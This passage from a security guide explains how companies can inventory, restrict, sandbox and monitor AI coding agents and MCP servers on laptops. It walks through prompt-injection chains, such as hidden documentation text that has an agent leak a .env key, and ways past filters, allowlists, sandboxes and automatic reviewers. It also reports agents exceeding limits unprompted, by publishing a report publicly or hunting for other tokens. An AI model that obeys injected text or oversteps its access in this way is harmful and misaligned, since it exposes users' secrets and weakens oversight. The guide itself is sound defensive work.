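The developer therefore has to trust the program, the descriptions and the results. A malicious program can act as soon as it starts, even if the model never calls a tool. The new MCP entry in the Codex attack worked so well because its start command was malicious. A false description can also do harm before anyone uses the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions. And a legitimate server can return a malicious result, such as a fake error report fetched from somewhere else.

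A local MCP server can read and change whatever the developer can, unless something restricts it. On a typical laptop, that includes source code, SSH keys, other agents' settings and any passwords stored in plain text. The server's tool list doesn't limit this access. A server that offers only a tool for looking up tickets can still open the developer's Documents folder, because the operating system gives it the permissions of the developer's account.

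A remote server receives whatever the agent sends it but can't read her disk directly. It may also hold a token for the company's ticket system or customer database. If someone used that token to steal data, the theft would appear in the records of that system or database, and perhaps nowhere on the laptop.

Many agents ask users for approval before starting a new server or calling one of its tools. This helps if users know what they are approving, but the server's author writes the tools' names and descriptions, and users can't tell from them what the program will do or whether the author will change the tools later. For this reason, the Center for Internet Security asks companies to block newly added tools by default.

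Developers can also install skills, which are often just folders of text and scripts, with no signature and no check of the author's reputation. In a test described by Adversa AI, one malicious skill got past all eight open-source scanners, partly because its instructions had been reworded.

### SAFE-MCP, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Three community projects collect attacks of this kind. SAFE-MCP belongs to a special interest group within OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group, which is also responsible for model signing. OWASP publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a knowledge base called ATLAS.

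| Project | Attacks it lists | Mitigations | Controls an assessor can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MCP | Specific techniques against MCP, grouped by the attacker's aim | Yes, linked to techniques | No |
| OWASP's agentic list | Ten broad risks, with example scenarios | Yes, as advice under each risk | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques against AI systems in general, with case studies | Yes, linked to techniques | No |

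OWASP's list is the easiest to start with and is useful for explaining the problem to managers. Prompt Security places a malicious AGENTS.md under two of OWASP's entries, ASI01 (agent goal hijack) and ASI02 (tool misuse). Categories this broad are less helpful to an engineer who has to decide which file to monitor. SAFE-MCP is more specific, but it covers only attacks that involve MCP. ATLAS covers much more than agents, and its case studies help a team judge which attacks have happened outside a laboratory.

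All three include mitigations, but a mitigation such as "limit the agent's permissions" isn't yet a control because it doesn't specify who must do what, how often, or what evidence an assessor should look for. An employer has to supply those details, and could do so by mapping each relevant attack to an existing control.

For example, a company could decide that a file in Downloads must never cause an agent to change its own settings. To test this, it could put a harmless instruction file there on a spare laptop, start the agent and check the settings afterwards. It would need to repeat the test, because if an agent follows the file half the time, as Claude Code did in Weizman and Samet's tests, a single test will miss the problem half the time. Ten independent tests would all miss it only about once in a thousand.

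OpenSSF's *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*, written with contributors from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat, helps developers write their own security-focused instructions for these assistants. A company that banned instruction files altogether would lose the benefit of such instructions.

### Where the catalogue controls fit

NIST's input validation control, SI-10, fits instruction files badly. It requires checks that input is valid, for example in its length, characters or range of values, partly to keep an interpreter from treating data as commands. But people write instruction files so that an agent will treat them as commands. Filters for suspicious wording can catch careless attacks, but they are weak as the only defence. Attackers who adjust their text can get past many published filters, according to a review of 78 studies cited in eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo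 Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

SI-10 is still useful for the inputs to an MCP server's tools. A tool that reads project files can reject any path outside the project, and one that looks up tickets can accept only a ticket number. These checks work even if an attacker has completely taken over the model's reasoning, because ordinary code enforces them. They don't protect against a malicious server.

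SC-18, on mobile code, is a closer match than it first appears because NIST's discussion of the control includes "content" as well as programs, provided that it can travel over a network and execute on another system. Miasma's configuration files seem to qualify. An AGENTS.md file is harder to classify because the agent acts on it without executing it. An assessor could reasonably decide either way, so a company that wants SC-18 to cover instruction files should name them in its policy, as it should for model files.

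The configuration controls are the most useful of the group. CM-3 requires an organisation to review and approve changes to anything it has placed under configuration control, and CM-6 requires it to set secure configurations and monitor departures from them. An agent's main settings file is in a known place and should rarely change, so a new MCP server or a different address for the model is worth an alert. In the Downloads case, such an alert could have exposed the Codex attack without anyone interpreting the text that caused it. The Claude Code attack changed a settings file in the project's folder, so the company would need to monitor project settings files too.

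For instruction files inside a project, the same controls depend on code review. Developers often have good reasons to change these files, so people would soon ignore alerts for every change. The company should instead require a second person to approve changes to these files and to any settings that run commands. It should enforce this requirement in the code host, where a commit's title can't switch it off. The requirement protects only the company's own repositories, so a developer who copies someone else's project gets whatever its maintainers accepted.

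SI-7, the integrity control, can cover some of what remains. NVIDIA recommends using endpoint security tools to protect AGENTS.md and watch for unexpected changes. Such monitoring would produce many false alarms in an active project but very few in Downloads, where hardly anyone keeps an instruction file on purpose. A rule that reports any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md appearing there would take few resources to run. It would miss the same text under another name, which an agent could still read if the user asked it to.

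## Finding, allowing and configuring AI software

A company can't restrict an agent's MCP servers or watch its settings files until it knows which laptops have the agent. Ordinary inventories often don't show this, because developers can install most AI tools in their own folders.

### What an ordinary inventory misses

Device management will normally list the editor and any desktop assistant, such as ChatGPT, on the laptop of the developer from the earlier examples, but it will probably miss most of the other AI software there.

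| Item | Where to look | Does an ordinary inventory list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop assistants and AI editors | The system's list of applications | Usually, but it may miss copies installed for one user |
| Command-line agents | The user's own program folders and npm's list of global packages | Often not |
| Editor extensions | The editor's folder in the user's home folder | No |
| MCP servers | The settings of each agent and each project | No |
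| Packages | Each project's folder or Python environment | No |
| Model files | Download folders and the caches of tools such as Ollama | No |
| Models built into a browser or system | The browser's or system's own folders | Only as part of the browser or system |

The company can find many of these items by running a script on each laptop through device management. Microsoft's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* gives a command that lists every VS Code extension with its version. The script must run this command under the developer's account, because extensions are installed separately for each user.

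To find MCP servers, the script has to read every agent's settings files. It should collect only each server's command or web address, because these files often hold access tokens and copying them whole would put the tokens in the inventory.

Model files are harder to search for by name. Many have recognisable extensions such as .safetensors or .gguf, but Ollama names its model files by hash, without an extension. A script can instead look for very large files and read the first few bytes, since every GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF". It can then hash each file once and compare the result with the hashes in the company's AI bills of materials. These searches will not find the hosted models that most coding agents use.

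### Microsoft Defender's search for agents

EDR products have begun to find some AI software. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product that many companies with Windows laptops already have, looks for a fixed list of agents and the MCP servers in their settings. The list includes command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex, editors such as Cursor, extensions such as Cline, and desktop programs such as Ollama. It doesn't include packages or model files, so Defender may show that a laptop has Ollama without showing which models Ollama has downloaded.

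For each agent, Microsoft Defender records the version, the user, the device, when the agent was first detected, and any MCP servers detected. Defender also shows whether the agent automatically approves its own actions. This may be the most useful detail for a security team with hundreds of agents to review, because an agent that can run commands without a user's approval is a more urgent problem than one that needs it.

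Defender counts an agent once for each user and device. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device, it appears as one entry. This keeps the list short, but a team investigating a suspicious project would still have to check that project's settings.

The team can also search for agents on the laptops of people with the broadest access to company systems. The results show what a hijacked agent could reach, but not what any agent has done.

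In June, Microsoft (2026) listed Defender's discovery as a preview for Windows only. An October entry in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's announcements, covers both Windows and macOS. It labels discovery as a preview only in WSL, a system for running Linux programs inside Windows. This implies that discovery is now generally available elsewhere, though the entry doesn't say so explicitly. The WSL exception matters because many developers who use Windows run their command-line agents there.

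The preview also required a Plan 2 licence and Defender as the laptop's active antivirus. A company that used another antivirus product alongside Defender's EDR might therefore have seen an empty list and concluded that it had no agents.

Defender can also block some attacks on agents as they happen (covered in the next section). The independent analyst Miller (2026) wrote in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that this protection covers a "narrow but important range" of agents.

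Microsoft has two other sources of information about AI software on Windows devices. A preview feature in Intune, its device management product, can collect details of local agents, including whether an agent belongs to one user or the whole device, according to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory for Better AI Visibility*. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a registry on each device where app developers can list their MCP servers for agents to find (Microsoft, 2025). Administrators can manage the registry, but it isn't a full list because a developer can still add a server directly to a coding agent's settings.

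Microsoft's documentation shows that existing tools can now detect well-known AI agents on laptops, although security vendors sometimes claim that such tools can't detect AI there at all. The tools could still miss an agent that isn't on Microsoft's list, or one that a developer wrote herself.

### What application allowlists can and can't stop

Once a company knows what AI software it has, it can decide what to allow. Windows has two built-in allowlisting systems, App Control for Business and the older AppLocker. On Macs, companies often use a separate product such as Santa. Phones are simpler to control, because most of their software comes from an app store and device management can limit which apps staff install.

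Allowlists work well for desktop assistants. A company that has chosen Claude can allow programs signed by Anthropic and leave other assistants off the list. Allowlists also suit staff who don't write software. If the company leaves Python and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) off the list for these staff, it stops the many local MCP servers that depend on those runtimes.

Developers usually need both programs. Suppose the developer's agent starts an MCP server with npx, a command that fetches a JavaScript package and runs it:

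1. The command starts Node.js.
2. Windows checks the Node.js program against the allowlist and lets it run.
3. Node.js downloads the package and reads its code.
4. The code runs inside the Node.js process that Windows has already approved.

Windows detects no new program at the fourth step, so it has nothing to check. The same happens when Python loads a malicious pickle file or an editor loads a tampered extension, as in the Cursor attack.

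App Control restricts scripts in PowerShell, Windows' own command language, because PowerShell checks with Windows before running them. Python and Node.js normally don't, so App Control doesn't normally restrict their scripts. It can separately check any compiled program or library in a package, so malware that relies on one might fail.

Many agents install themselves in the user's own folders. A rule that allows everything in such a folder would let the user, or an agent running as the user, run any program by putting it there, because both can write to the folder. A publisher rule avoids this problem.

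Neither kind of rule controls how an approved agent behaves. For example, the same signed program can start with its approval prompts on or off. A company could meet CM-7(5), NIST's allowlisting control, and still not control the extensions, packages and MCP servers running inside its approved programs. To control those, it needs the settings provided by the programs' makers.

### Managed settings in VS Code

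VS Code has a long list of policies that administrators can deploy through device management. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains that a policy overrides the same setting made by the user or by a project, so a repository can't turn it off. Several policies are relevant to the attacks described so far:

- AllowedExtensions limits extensions by publisher, name or exact version. VS Code disables an extension that is already installed if the list blocks it.
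- ExtensionsAutoUpdateDelay holds back automatic updates for a set number of hours after publication.
- ChatStrictMarketplaces limits agent plug-ins to approved marketplaces.
- ChatAllowManagedHooksOnly blocks hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work) unless they come from the company or a plug-in it requires.
- ChatStrictPluginOnlyCustomization blocks separate skills, hooks, instructions and MCP servers that come from the user or a project.

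The last of these is unusual because it covers instructions as well as code. It could therefore stop a project's instruction file from reaching the model, whether the file is useful or malicious.

When someone installs an extension from a local file, VS Code checks only the name declared in the file against AllowedExtensions. A file declaring the name anthropic.claude-code would therefore match a rule allowing Anthropic's extension, even if someone else made it. Microsoft says the policy doesn't verify where the file came from, prevent later changes to the extension's files, or limit what the extension can do when it runs.

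A private marketplace helps with the first problem if a company hosts approved copies itself and prevents developers from installing local files. It requires a GitHub Enterprise or business Copilot subscription.

### Copilot's managed settings

GitHub Copilot has a separate settings file for companies, which became generally available in July, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Lists of allowed MCP servers followed in August. An administrator can keep the file on GitHub, where Copilot fetches it, or put it on laptops through device management.

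GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes three ways to identify an MCP server: by its name, its web address or the exact command that starts it. GitHub warns against relying on names, because the user chooses them. A developer could call any server "tickets" and match a rule that allows that name.

Allowing a specific command is better, but it still doesn't identify the program that will run. One of GitHub's example rules allows a command that fetches the latest version of Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers. A developer couldn't add arguments to that command, but it could fetch different code tomorrow. A company that wants to approve one version should put the version number in the command. Even then, the package's dependencies might change.

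When several managed sources each supply an allowlist, a server must be on every allowlist to run, but a single denylist is enough to block it. A company can't block Copilot's built-in servers with these lists.

These settings apply fully only when Copilot runs the agent. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex through harnesses, Microsoft's term for the software that passes a model's requests to tools and asks the user for approval. These harnesses can't enforce Copilot's settings, so VS Code turns the harnesses off by default when a company uses those settings. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains how an administrator can allow them again in VS Code 1.147 and later. They then run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, MCP servers and plug-ins.

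This default will annoy some developers, but it is sensible. Without it, the company's rules would appear to be active in the editor but wouldn't apply to the agent someone was using.

### Managed settings in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code can take a company's policy from four sources. From highest to lowest priority, these are Anthropic's admin console (or a company gateway), device management, a file in a system folder, and a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit. By default, according to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the first source that contains any policy and ignores most of the content in the others.

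A company could lose its policy by accident this way. If the security team deployed permission rules through device management and a colleague later set a default model in the admin console, Claude Code would follow the console and ignore the permission rules on the device. It wouldn't warn the developer, although its /status command lists the sources it skipped. A few settings, including the MCP denylist, still apply from every source an administrator controls. Companies can also configure recent versions to merge the sources.

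Users and repositories can't override values in the policy that Claude Code applies, but they can add to some lists. For example, if a company allows only its ticket server, a developer can allow another in her own settings unless the company also sets allowManagedMcpServersOnly. Anthropic offers a stricter option, a file named managed-mcp.json, which gives every user a fixed set of servers and prevents them from adding more.

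Codex distinguishes rules from preferences more clearly. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change but which Codex restores the next time it starts. A company that sets its approval policy as a managed default therefore relies on developers not to change it.

With the right requirements, the Codex attack from the Downloads folder should have failed in two places. A list of approved servers would have disabled the malicious MCP server, and OpenAI's example requirements forbid the unrestricted second session. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in the sandbox.

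Codex checks a local server against the approved list by its name and command, so an entry that approves npx may allow any package that npx can fetch. A company could avoid this by installing the server and approving the server's own command instead of npx.

The products also rank their sources of settings differently. Claude Code and Codex put settings from the vendor's cloud service above those from device management, while Copilot does the reverse. When one source omits a setting, Codex takes it from the next source, but Claude Code does so only if the company configures it to. An administrator who manages all three can't assume that one arrangement will have the same result in each.

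### An example policy

The following Claude Code policy, written for an invented company, would suit the developer's laptop. It should go in managed-settings.json or the equivalent device management profile.

```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(./.env)"]
  },
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
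  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tickets.example.com/*" }
  ],
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "example-co/approved-plugins" }
  ]
}
```

The first line makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. The permissions block prevents anyone from turning off all approval prompts and stops the agent from reading SSH keys or a common type of password file. The remaining lines allow one remote MCP server and one plug-in marketplace.

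| What happens on the laptop | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer tries to turn off all approval prompts | Claude Code keeps them on |
| A repository's settings allow a command without a prompt | Claude Code ignores that rule |
| The developer adds the company's ticket server | The server loads |
| An agent adds a local MCP server to its settings | The server doesn't load |
| The developer adds a plug-in from another marketplace | Claude Code refuses it |
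| A repository contains a malicious AGENTS.md | The model can still read it |
| The developer installs Codex | The policy has no effect on it |

The rules against reading files restrict Claude Code's own file tools, but a Python script that the agent writes and runs may still open the same files unless a sandbox prevents it.

The policy also depends on the developer not being an administrator on her laptop, since an administrator can edit the file. Device management can restore the original file on a schedule, but this limits the damage from careless changes more than from deliberate ones by a determined attacker.

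### When a policy fails to load

A policy can also fail because of a typing mistake or a lost connection. The products handle this very differently, even within one editor.

| Product | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | The list of allowed extensions has a syntax error | VS Code doesn't apply the list |
| Copilot | The rules for MCP servers are malformed | Copilot blocks the servers |
| Claude Code | The managed settings file isn't valid JSON | Claude Code refuses to start |
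| Claude Code | The system denies it permission to read its only policy file | Claude Code starts without the policy |
| Codex | It can't fetch the cloud requirements and has no valid saved copy | Codex starts without them |

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes Copilot's approach as failing closed, which is safer but can stop people from working. The VS Code result is the most worrying for an employer because one misplaced comma in an update to the list could allow every extension on every laptop. Administrators can reduce the risk by testing each change on one laptop first.

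A company can put the most important requirements for Codex on the device as well as in the cloud, so an attacker who blocked the connection to OpenAI's configuration service would gain much less.

### AI built into systems and browsers

A company has to turn off a laptop's built-in AI features individually, because leaving them off an allowlist would usually mean blocking the browser or operating system too.

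Apple lets companies use device management to turn off Apple Intelligence features such as Writing Tools (which rewrites text), Image Playground and mail summaries, along with the connection to outside services such as ChatGPT. On iPhones, many of these restrictions work only under supervision, a stricter form of management for devices that the company owns. The ChatGPT connection is a sensible place to start, since it can send an employee's text to another company. Turning off these features doesn't necessarily stop other apps from using Apple's on-device model, which Apple makes available to app developers.

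Windows Recall regularly saves snapshots of the screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. On managed business devices, Recall stays off until an administrator allows it, and each user must then agree to save snapshots. Administrators can exclude particular apps and websites and limit how long Windows keeps the snapshots.

An older Windows policy, "Turn off Windows Copilot", applied to a sidebar that was part of Windows. Microsoft later made Copilot a separate app, so a laptop may have the old policy set correctly and still have the app. Companies can uninstall the app or block it with an allowlist.

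Chrome can download Gemini Nano, a small Google model, in the background. The files take up several gigabytes, but a software inventory will show only the version of Chrome. The GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings policy stops the download, and Microsoft's Edge browser has a policy with the same name for its own local model.

For most companies, a browser model that summarises text is less risky than a coding agent, because it can't run commands or read project files. Browser features that click buttons and fill in forms for the user need more attention, since a malicious page might be able to direct them. Blocking the local model doesn't turn off features that use a cloud model.

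### What configuration benchmarks require

NIST's control on configuration settings, CM-6, leaves the choice of settings to each organisation. Many therefore adopt a published benchmark, which lists a recommended value for each setting in a product. The Center for Internet Security publishes a large set of these, called the CIS Benchmarks, which are separate from its CIS Controls.

Its benchmark for VS Code recommends turning off MCP completely, as Tenable's *1.1.1 (L2) Ensure 'ChatMCP' is set to 'Disabled'* shows. This is a Level 2 recommendation, for organisations that will accept some loss of function for better security. The closest NIST control is CM-7 (least functionality).

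The stated reason for the recommendation is that an MCP server might disclose information to whoever runs it. This is true of remote servers, but a local server can also run malicious code on the laptop, which seems a stronger reason to restrict it. A company that needs an MCP server for its ticket system can't follow the recommendation as written, but it could record an exception and use an allowlist to permit only the servers it needs. The setting applies only to VS Code, so Claude Code in a terminal could still start a server.

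US defence configuration guides, known as STIGs, similarly restrict built-in AI. The Windows 11 guide requires organisations to disable Copilot in Windows, and the macOS 15 guide requires them to turn off several Apple Intelligence features. The Copilot requirement also corresponds to CM-7.

The macOS Security Compliance Project, an open-source project led by NIST and other US agencies, turns such requirements into settings and scripts that administrators can deploy. It links each rule to controls in SP 800-53. For macOS 15, it has rules for turning off Writing Tools, Image Playground and connections to outside AI services. These rules map to CM-7 and also to AC-20, which covers the use of external systems, because such features can send data elsewhere.

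Most of these rules turn a feature off. That is fine for Genmoji, Apple's tool for making custom emoji, which few people need for work, but it is less useful for coding agents, which many companies want their developers to use. None of the three bodies has a well-known benchmark for Claude Code or Codex, so a company has to build its own from the vendors' documentation.

Automated checks against a benchmark usually read the value stored on the laptop, but the effect of that value can depend on which harness runs the agent. Microsoft gives the example of a VS Code policy that marks a tool as not eligible for automatic approval. In the older Local harness, the user has to approve every use. In the Copilot harness, the same policy removes the option to approve everything for the session, but other forms of automatic approval can still let the tool run without the user's confirmation. A scanner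 would report the same correct value in both cases, so the company also needs to test the tool in each harness its developers use.

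## Limiting and recording what agents do on a device

Allowlists and managed settings control which agents and tools can start on a laptop. An approved agent can still read a malicious web page, so a company also needs to limit what the agent can do with the developer's permissions and record what it does.

How well a limit holds depends on what enforces it. An agent has a model that proposes actions and a program on the laptop that carries them out. Malicious text can mislead the model, but it has no effect on rules that the operating system or the network enforces.

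### An agent that leaks a key

Suppose the developer asks her agent how to set up a payment library. The library's documentation contains hidden text telling agents to send the project's .env file, which holds a payment service's secret key, to an outside address. If nothing restricts the agent, the attack goes like this:

1. The agent fetches the page, and the model reads the hidden text.
2. The model asks to read .env, and the agent opens it with the developer's permissions.
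3. The agent sends the file's contents to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers.
4. The model asks to run a command that posts the contents to the attacker's address.
5. The laptop makes the connection.
6. The attacker uses the key.

| Step | Control | What enforces it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan for injected instructions | The vendor's service or EDR | Warns the model or stops the agent, if the scan recognises the text |
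| 2 | Rule against reading .env | The agent's program for its own file tools, the operating system for commands | Stops the read |
| 4 | Approval prompt | The agent's program and the developer | Stops the command if she notices the problem |
| 4 | Automatic reviewer | A second model | Stops the command if the reviewer judges it dangerous |
| 5 | Network sandbox | The operating system and a proxy on the laptop | Refuses an unapproved address |
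| 5 | Company firewall | The company's network | Refuses a blocked address, if the laptop's traffic passes through the firewall |
| 6 | Short-lived key with few permissions | The payment service | Limits what the attacker can do, and for how long |

The secret first leaves the laptop at step 3, when it goes to the vendor. Anthropic warns that isolating Claude Code doesn't change what it sends to the model. A company that doesn't want the vendor to receive its secrets therefore has to stop the attack by step 2.

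### File sandboxes

When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system applies the same access limits to the command and any program it starts. It blocks any attempt to exceed those limits, regardless of what the model has read.

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code restrict writing more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can change files in the project folder but can read almost any file the developer can. Anthropic says the readable files include credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. In the example, the default sandbox would let a command read .env.

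Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it runs only in WSL2. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. A guide from the University of Vermont (2026) shows that permission rules and sandbox rules cover different tools. A company therefore needs both to protect .env files.

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside it. Claude Code normally asks the developer first, but if she already has a rule allowing that command, the rule also covers the retry. Administrators can turn these retries off.

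The sandbox is better at protecting the agent's own configuration. Even inside the project folder, a sandboxed command can't change Claude Code's settings files or its list of MCP servers. A change of this kind gave the attacker in the Downloads case a lasting foothold in Codex.

### Limits on outbound connections

On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks each address against a list of allowed domains. On a Mac, the sandbox by default blocks connections that don't go to the proxy. The list starts empty, and in manual mode the developer decides whether to allow each new address. Codex gives commands no internet access unless the user asks for it.

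In May, OpenAI (2026) described its own network policy for Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. One example rule blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. OpenAI also limits Codex's web searches to pages in OpenAI's cache. This matters because an agent can leak a secret without running a command, by including it in the web address of a page it requests.

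Claude Code's fetching tool follows its own permission rules rather than the sandbox's domain list. If a company sets up only the sandbox, the tool could still reach domains that the sandbox would block.

An allowlist of sites does little to keep data from getting out if an allowed site accepts uploads from anyone. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to allow this, and the Miasma worm uploaded stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories. Many developers couldn't work if GitHub were blocked. Anthropic also says that its proxy relies on the hostname a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one.

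A company firewall is harder for malware on the laptop to change, but it usually can't distinguish the agent's traffic from the developer's. If she needs a site in her browser, the firewall will probably let the agent reach it too. It also doesn't protect a laptop at home unless the laptop sends its traffic through the company's network.

### How often people approve dangerous commands

Approval prompts work only if the agent's program pauses for an answer and the developer understands what she is approving. A misled model can't skip the prompt, but the developer may see only a plausible command and not the web page that led to it.

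Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when the decision is less routine.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for approval, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, it replaced the prompt for an ordinary command with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

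The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so employees might be more careful with company code. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to that environment, and it suggests that adding prompts can make each one less useful.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Sandboxing is a safer way to reduce interruptions, because the agent can run commands inside a sandbox without asking for permission. TrueFoundry reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

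### Automatic reviewers

Both vendors now offer a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews requests to go outside the sandbox. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. OpenAI's description of Auto-review doesn't give an error rate.

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, but as of Anthropic's 22 October update, it was not yet the default for Enterprise customers. Administrators can turn it off.

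Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Hidden text in a page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. In the example, the reviewer would receive a question about a payment library followed by a command to post .env to an unknown address. It should block the command because the developer never asked for the file to be sent.

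All the available results come from Anthropic or from tests it arranged:

| Test | Result with auto mode |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Blocked 89% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic made changes |

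The second, third and fourth results are for an earlier version. The 52 real cases are a small sample, but they may be the most informative because nobody invented them to test the reviewer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

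Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July, with 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

This test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted attacks almost as well without it. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran with no prompts and no reviewer. The comparison between companies is also limited, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and didn't test the protections in either vendor's browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

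Agents can also leak data when nobody has attacked them. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching configuration files for other tokens. A scan for injected instructions would find nothing in either case, so a company also needs limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data.

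### Separate accounts

If an agent has its own account, the operating system can give it less access than the developer has. OpenAI does part of this on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no ready-made sandbox suited to a coding agent.

Wiesen's first version set environment variables that directed network traffic to a dead address. Ordinary tools used these settings, but a malicious program could ignore them and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block such connections, but it couldn't single out one group of commands running under the developer's account. He therefore had Codex create two local accounts for its commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound connections from one of them.

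The setup program lets both accounts read the developer's user folder, because Codex needs to read her projects and tools, but it doesn't let them write there freely. In the example, the command could still read .env, but it couldn't send the contents anywhere from the offline account.

Microsoft (2025) has announced a more general approach for agents that use Windows applications. Each agent has its own workspace and identity, so Windows can record its actions separately from the user's. The agent can access a limited set of folders, but these may include Documents and Downloads, where people often keep sensitive files.

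Microsoft has since released Execution Containers, which restrict agents on Windows 11. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that they became generally available in October and that Intune policies would follow for agents that support them. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview in which Intune keeps approved agents inside these containers and marks a laptop with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, after which the laptop loses access to company data.

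### Short-lived and hidden credentials

The service that accepts a credential decides when it expires and what it allows, so these limits still work if an attacker has taken over the agent and the laptop. The attacker would gain little from the payment key in the example if it could only read test transactions and expired after an hour. If the key never expired and could issue refunds, the company would have to notice the theft and cancel the key to stop the attacker from using it.

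In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent runs on a virtual machine and never receives the user's GitHub token. A proxy outside the machine holds the token and gives the agent a credential with narrower access. This is harder to do on a laptop, where developers' projects often already contain long-lived keys.

On a laptop, Claude Code can instead hide a credential from commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to approved hosts. An attacker who received the placeholder from a misled agent would learn nothing useful. This works only for sandboxed commands, and the proxy has to decrypt their traffic. On Macs, Claude Code blocks a masked credential file completely, so tools that log in with it stop working in the sandbox.

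OpenAI has Codex store its own login credentials in the operating system's keyring, which is safer than a plain-text file. But this doesn't protect other keys, such as those in a .env file.

### Why EDR records the agent as the user

When an AI agent runs a command that uploads a developer's .env file, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records the developer's name beside the command, because the agent and the commands it starts normally run under the developer's account. Shteinberg (2026) writes in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that local agents run as ordinary processes, which leaves security teams with little context for an investigation.

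If an agent on a developer's device runs a command that uploads a key, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can often show that the agent started the command. It generally can't show whether the developer asked for the upload, approved it without reading it, or knew nothing about it, so an analyst might suspect the developer of stealing the key.

The agent's own logs can answer some of these questions. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP activity and the connections its proxy allowed or refused. In the example, the two sources would record different things:

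| Question | EDR | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which command ran, and under which account? | Yes | The command, if the agent ran it |
| What had the developer asked for? | No | Yes, if the company logs prompts |
| Who or what approved the command? | No | Yes |
| What did the agent read beforehand? | Perhaps the file, but not the web page's text | Yes, if the log includes tool results |
| What did a program outside the agent's control do? | Yes | No |

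The last row matters for malicious local MCP servers, because the agent's log could look normal while EDR recorded the theft.

When an endpoint alert involves Codex at OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs and sends its analysis to the security team. This should save time, but the logs may contain the same malicious text that misled Codex. An attacker could write that text to mislead both agents, much as the group behind Dustmaker tried to mislead AI scanners. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the triage agent is right.

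### What Microsoft Defender can block

Microsoft Defender can now stop some attacks before the agent acts. It uses hooks, which are points where some agents let another program inspect their work. Microsoft says Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each response a tool returns. In the payment library example, Defender could detect the hidden text when the tool returned the page and stop the agent before it read .env.

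The feature began in June as a preview for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, and Shteinberg described support for Codex at the time as coming soon. In November, Microsoft's *defender news* (2026) announced that the feature was generally available on Windows and added OpenClaw and ChatGPT Desktop's chat to the agents it named. A company that uses Codex should check Microsoft's full list of supported agents before relying on the feature.

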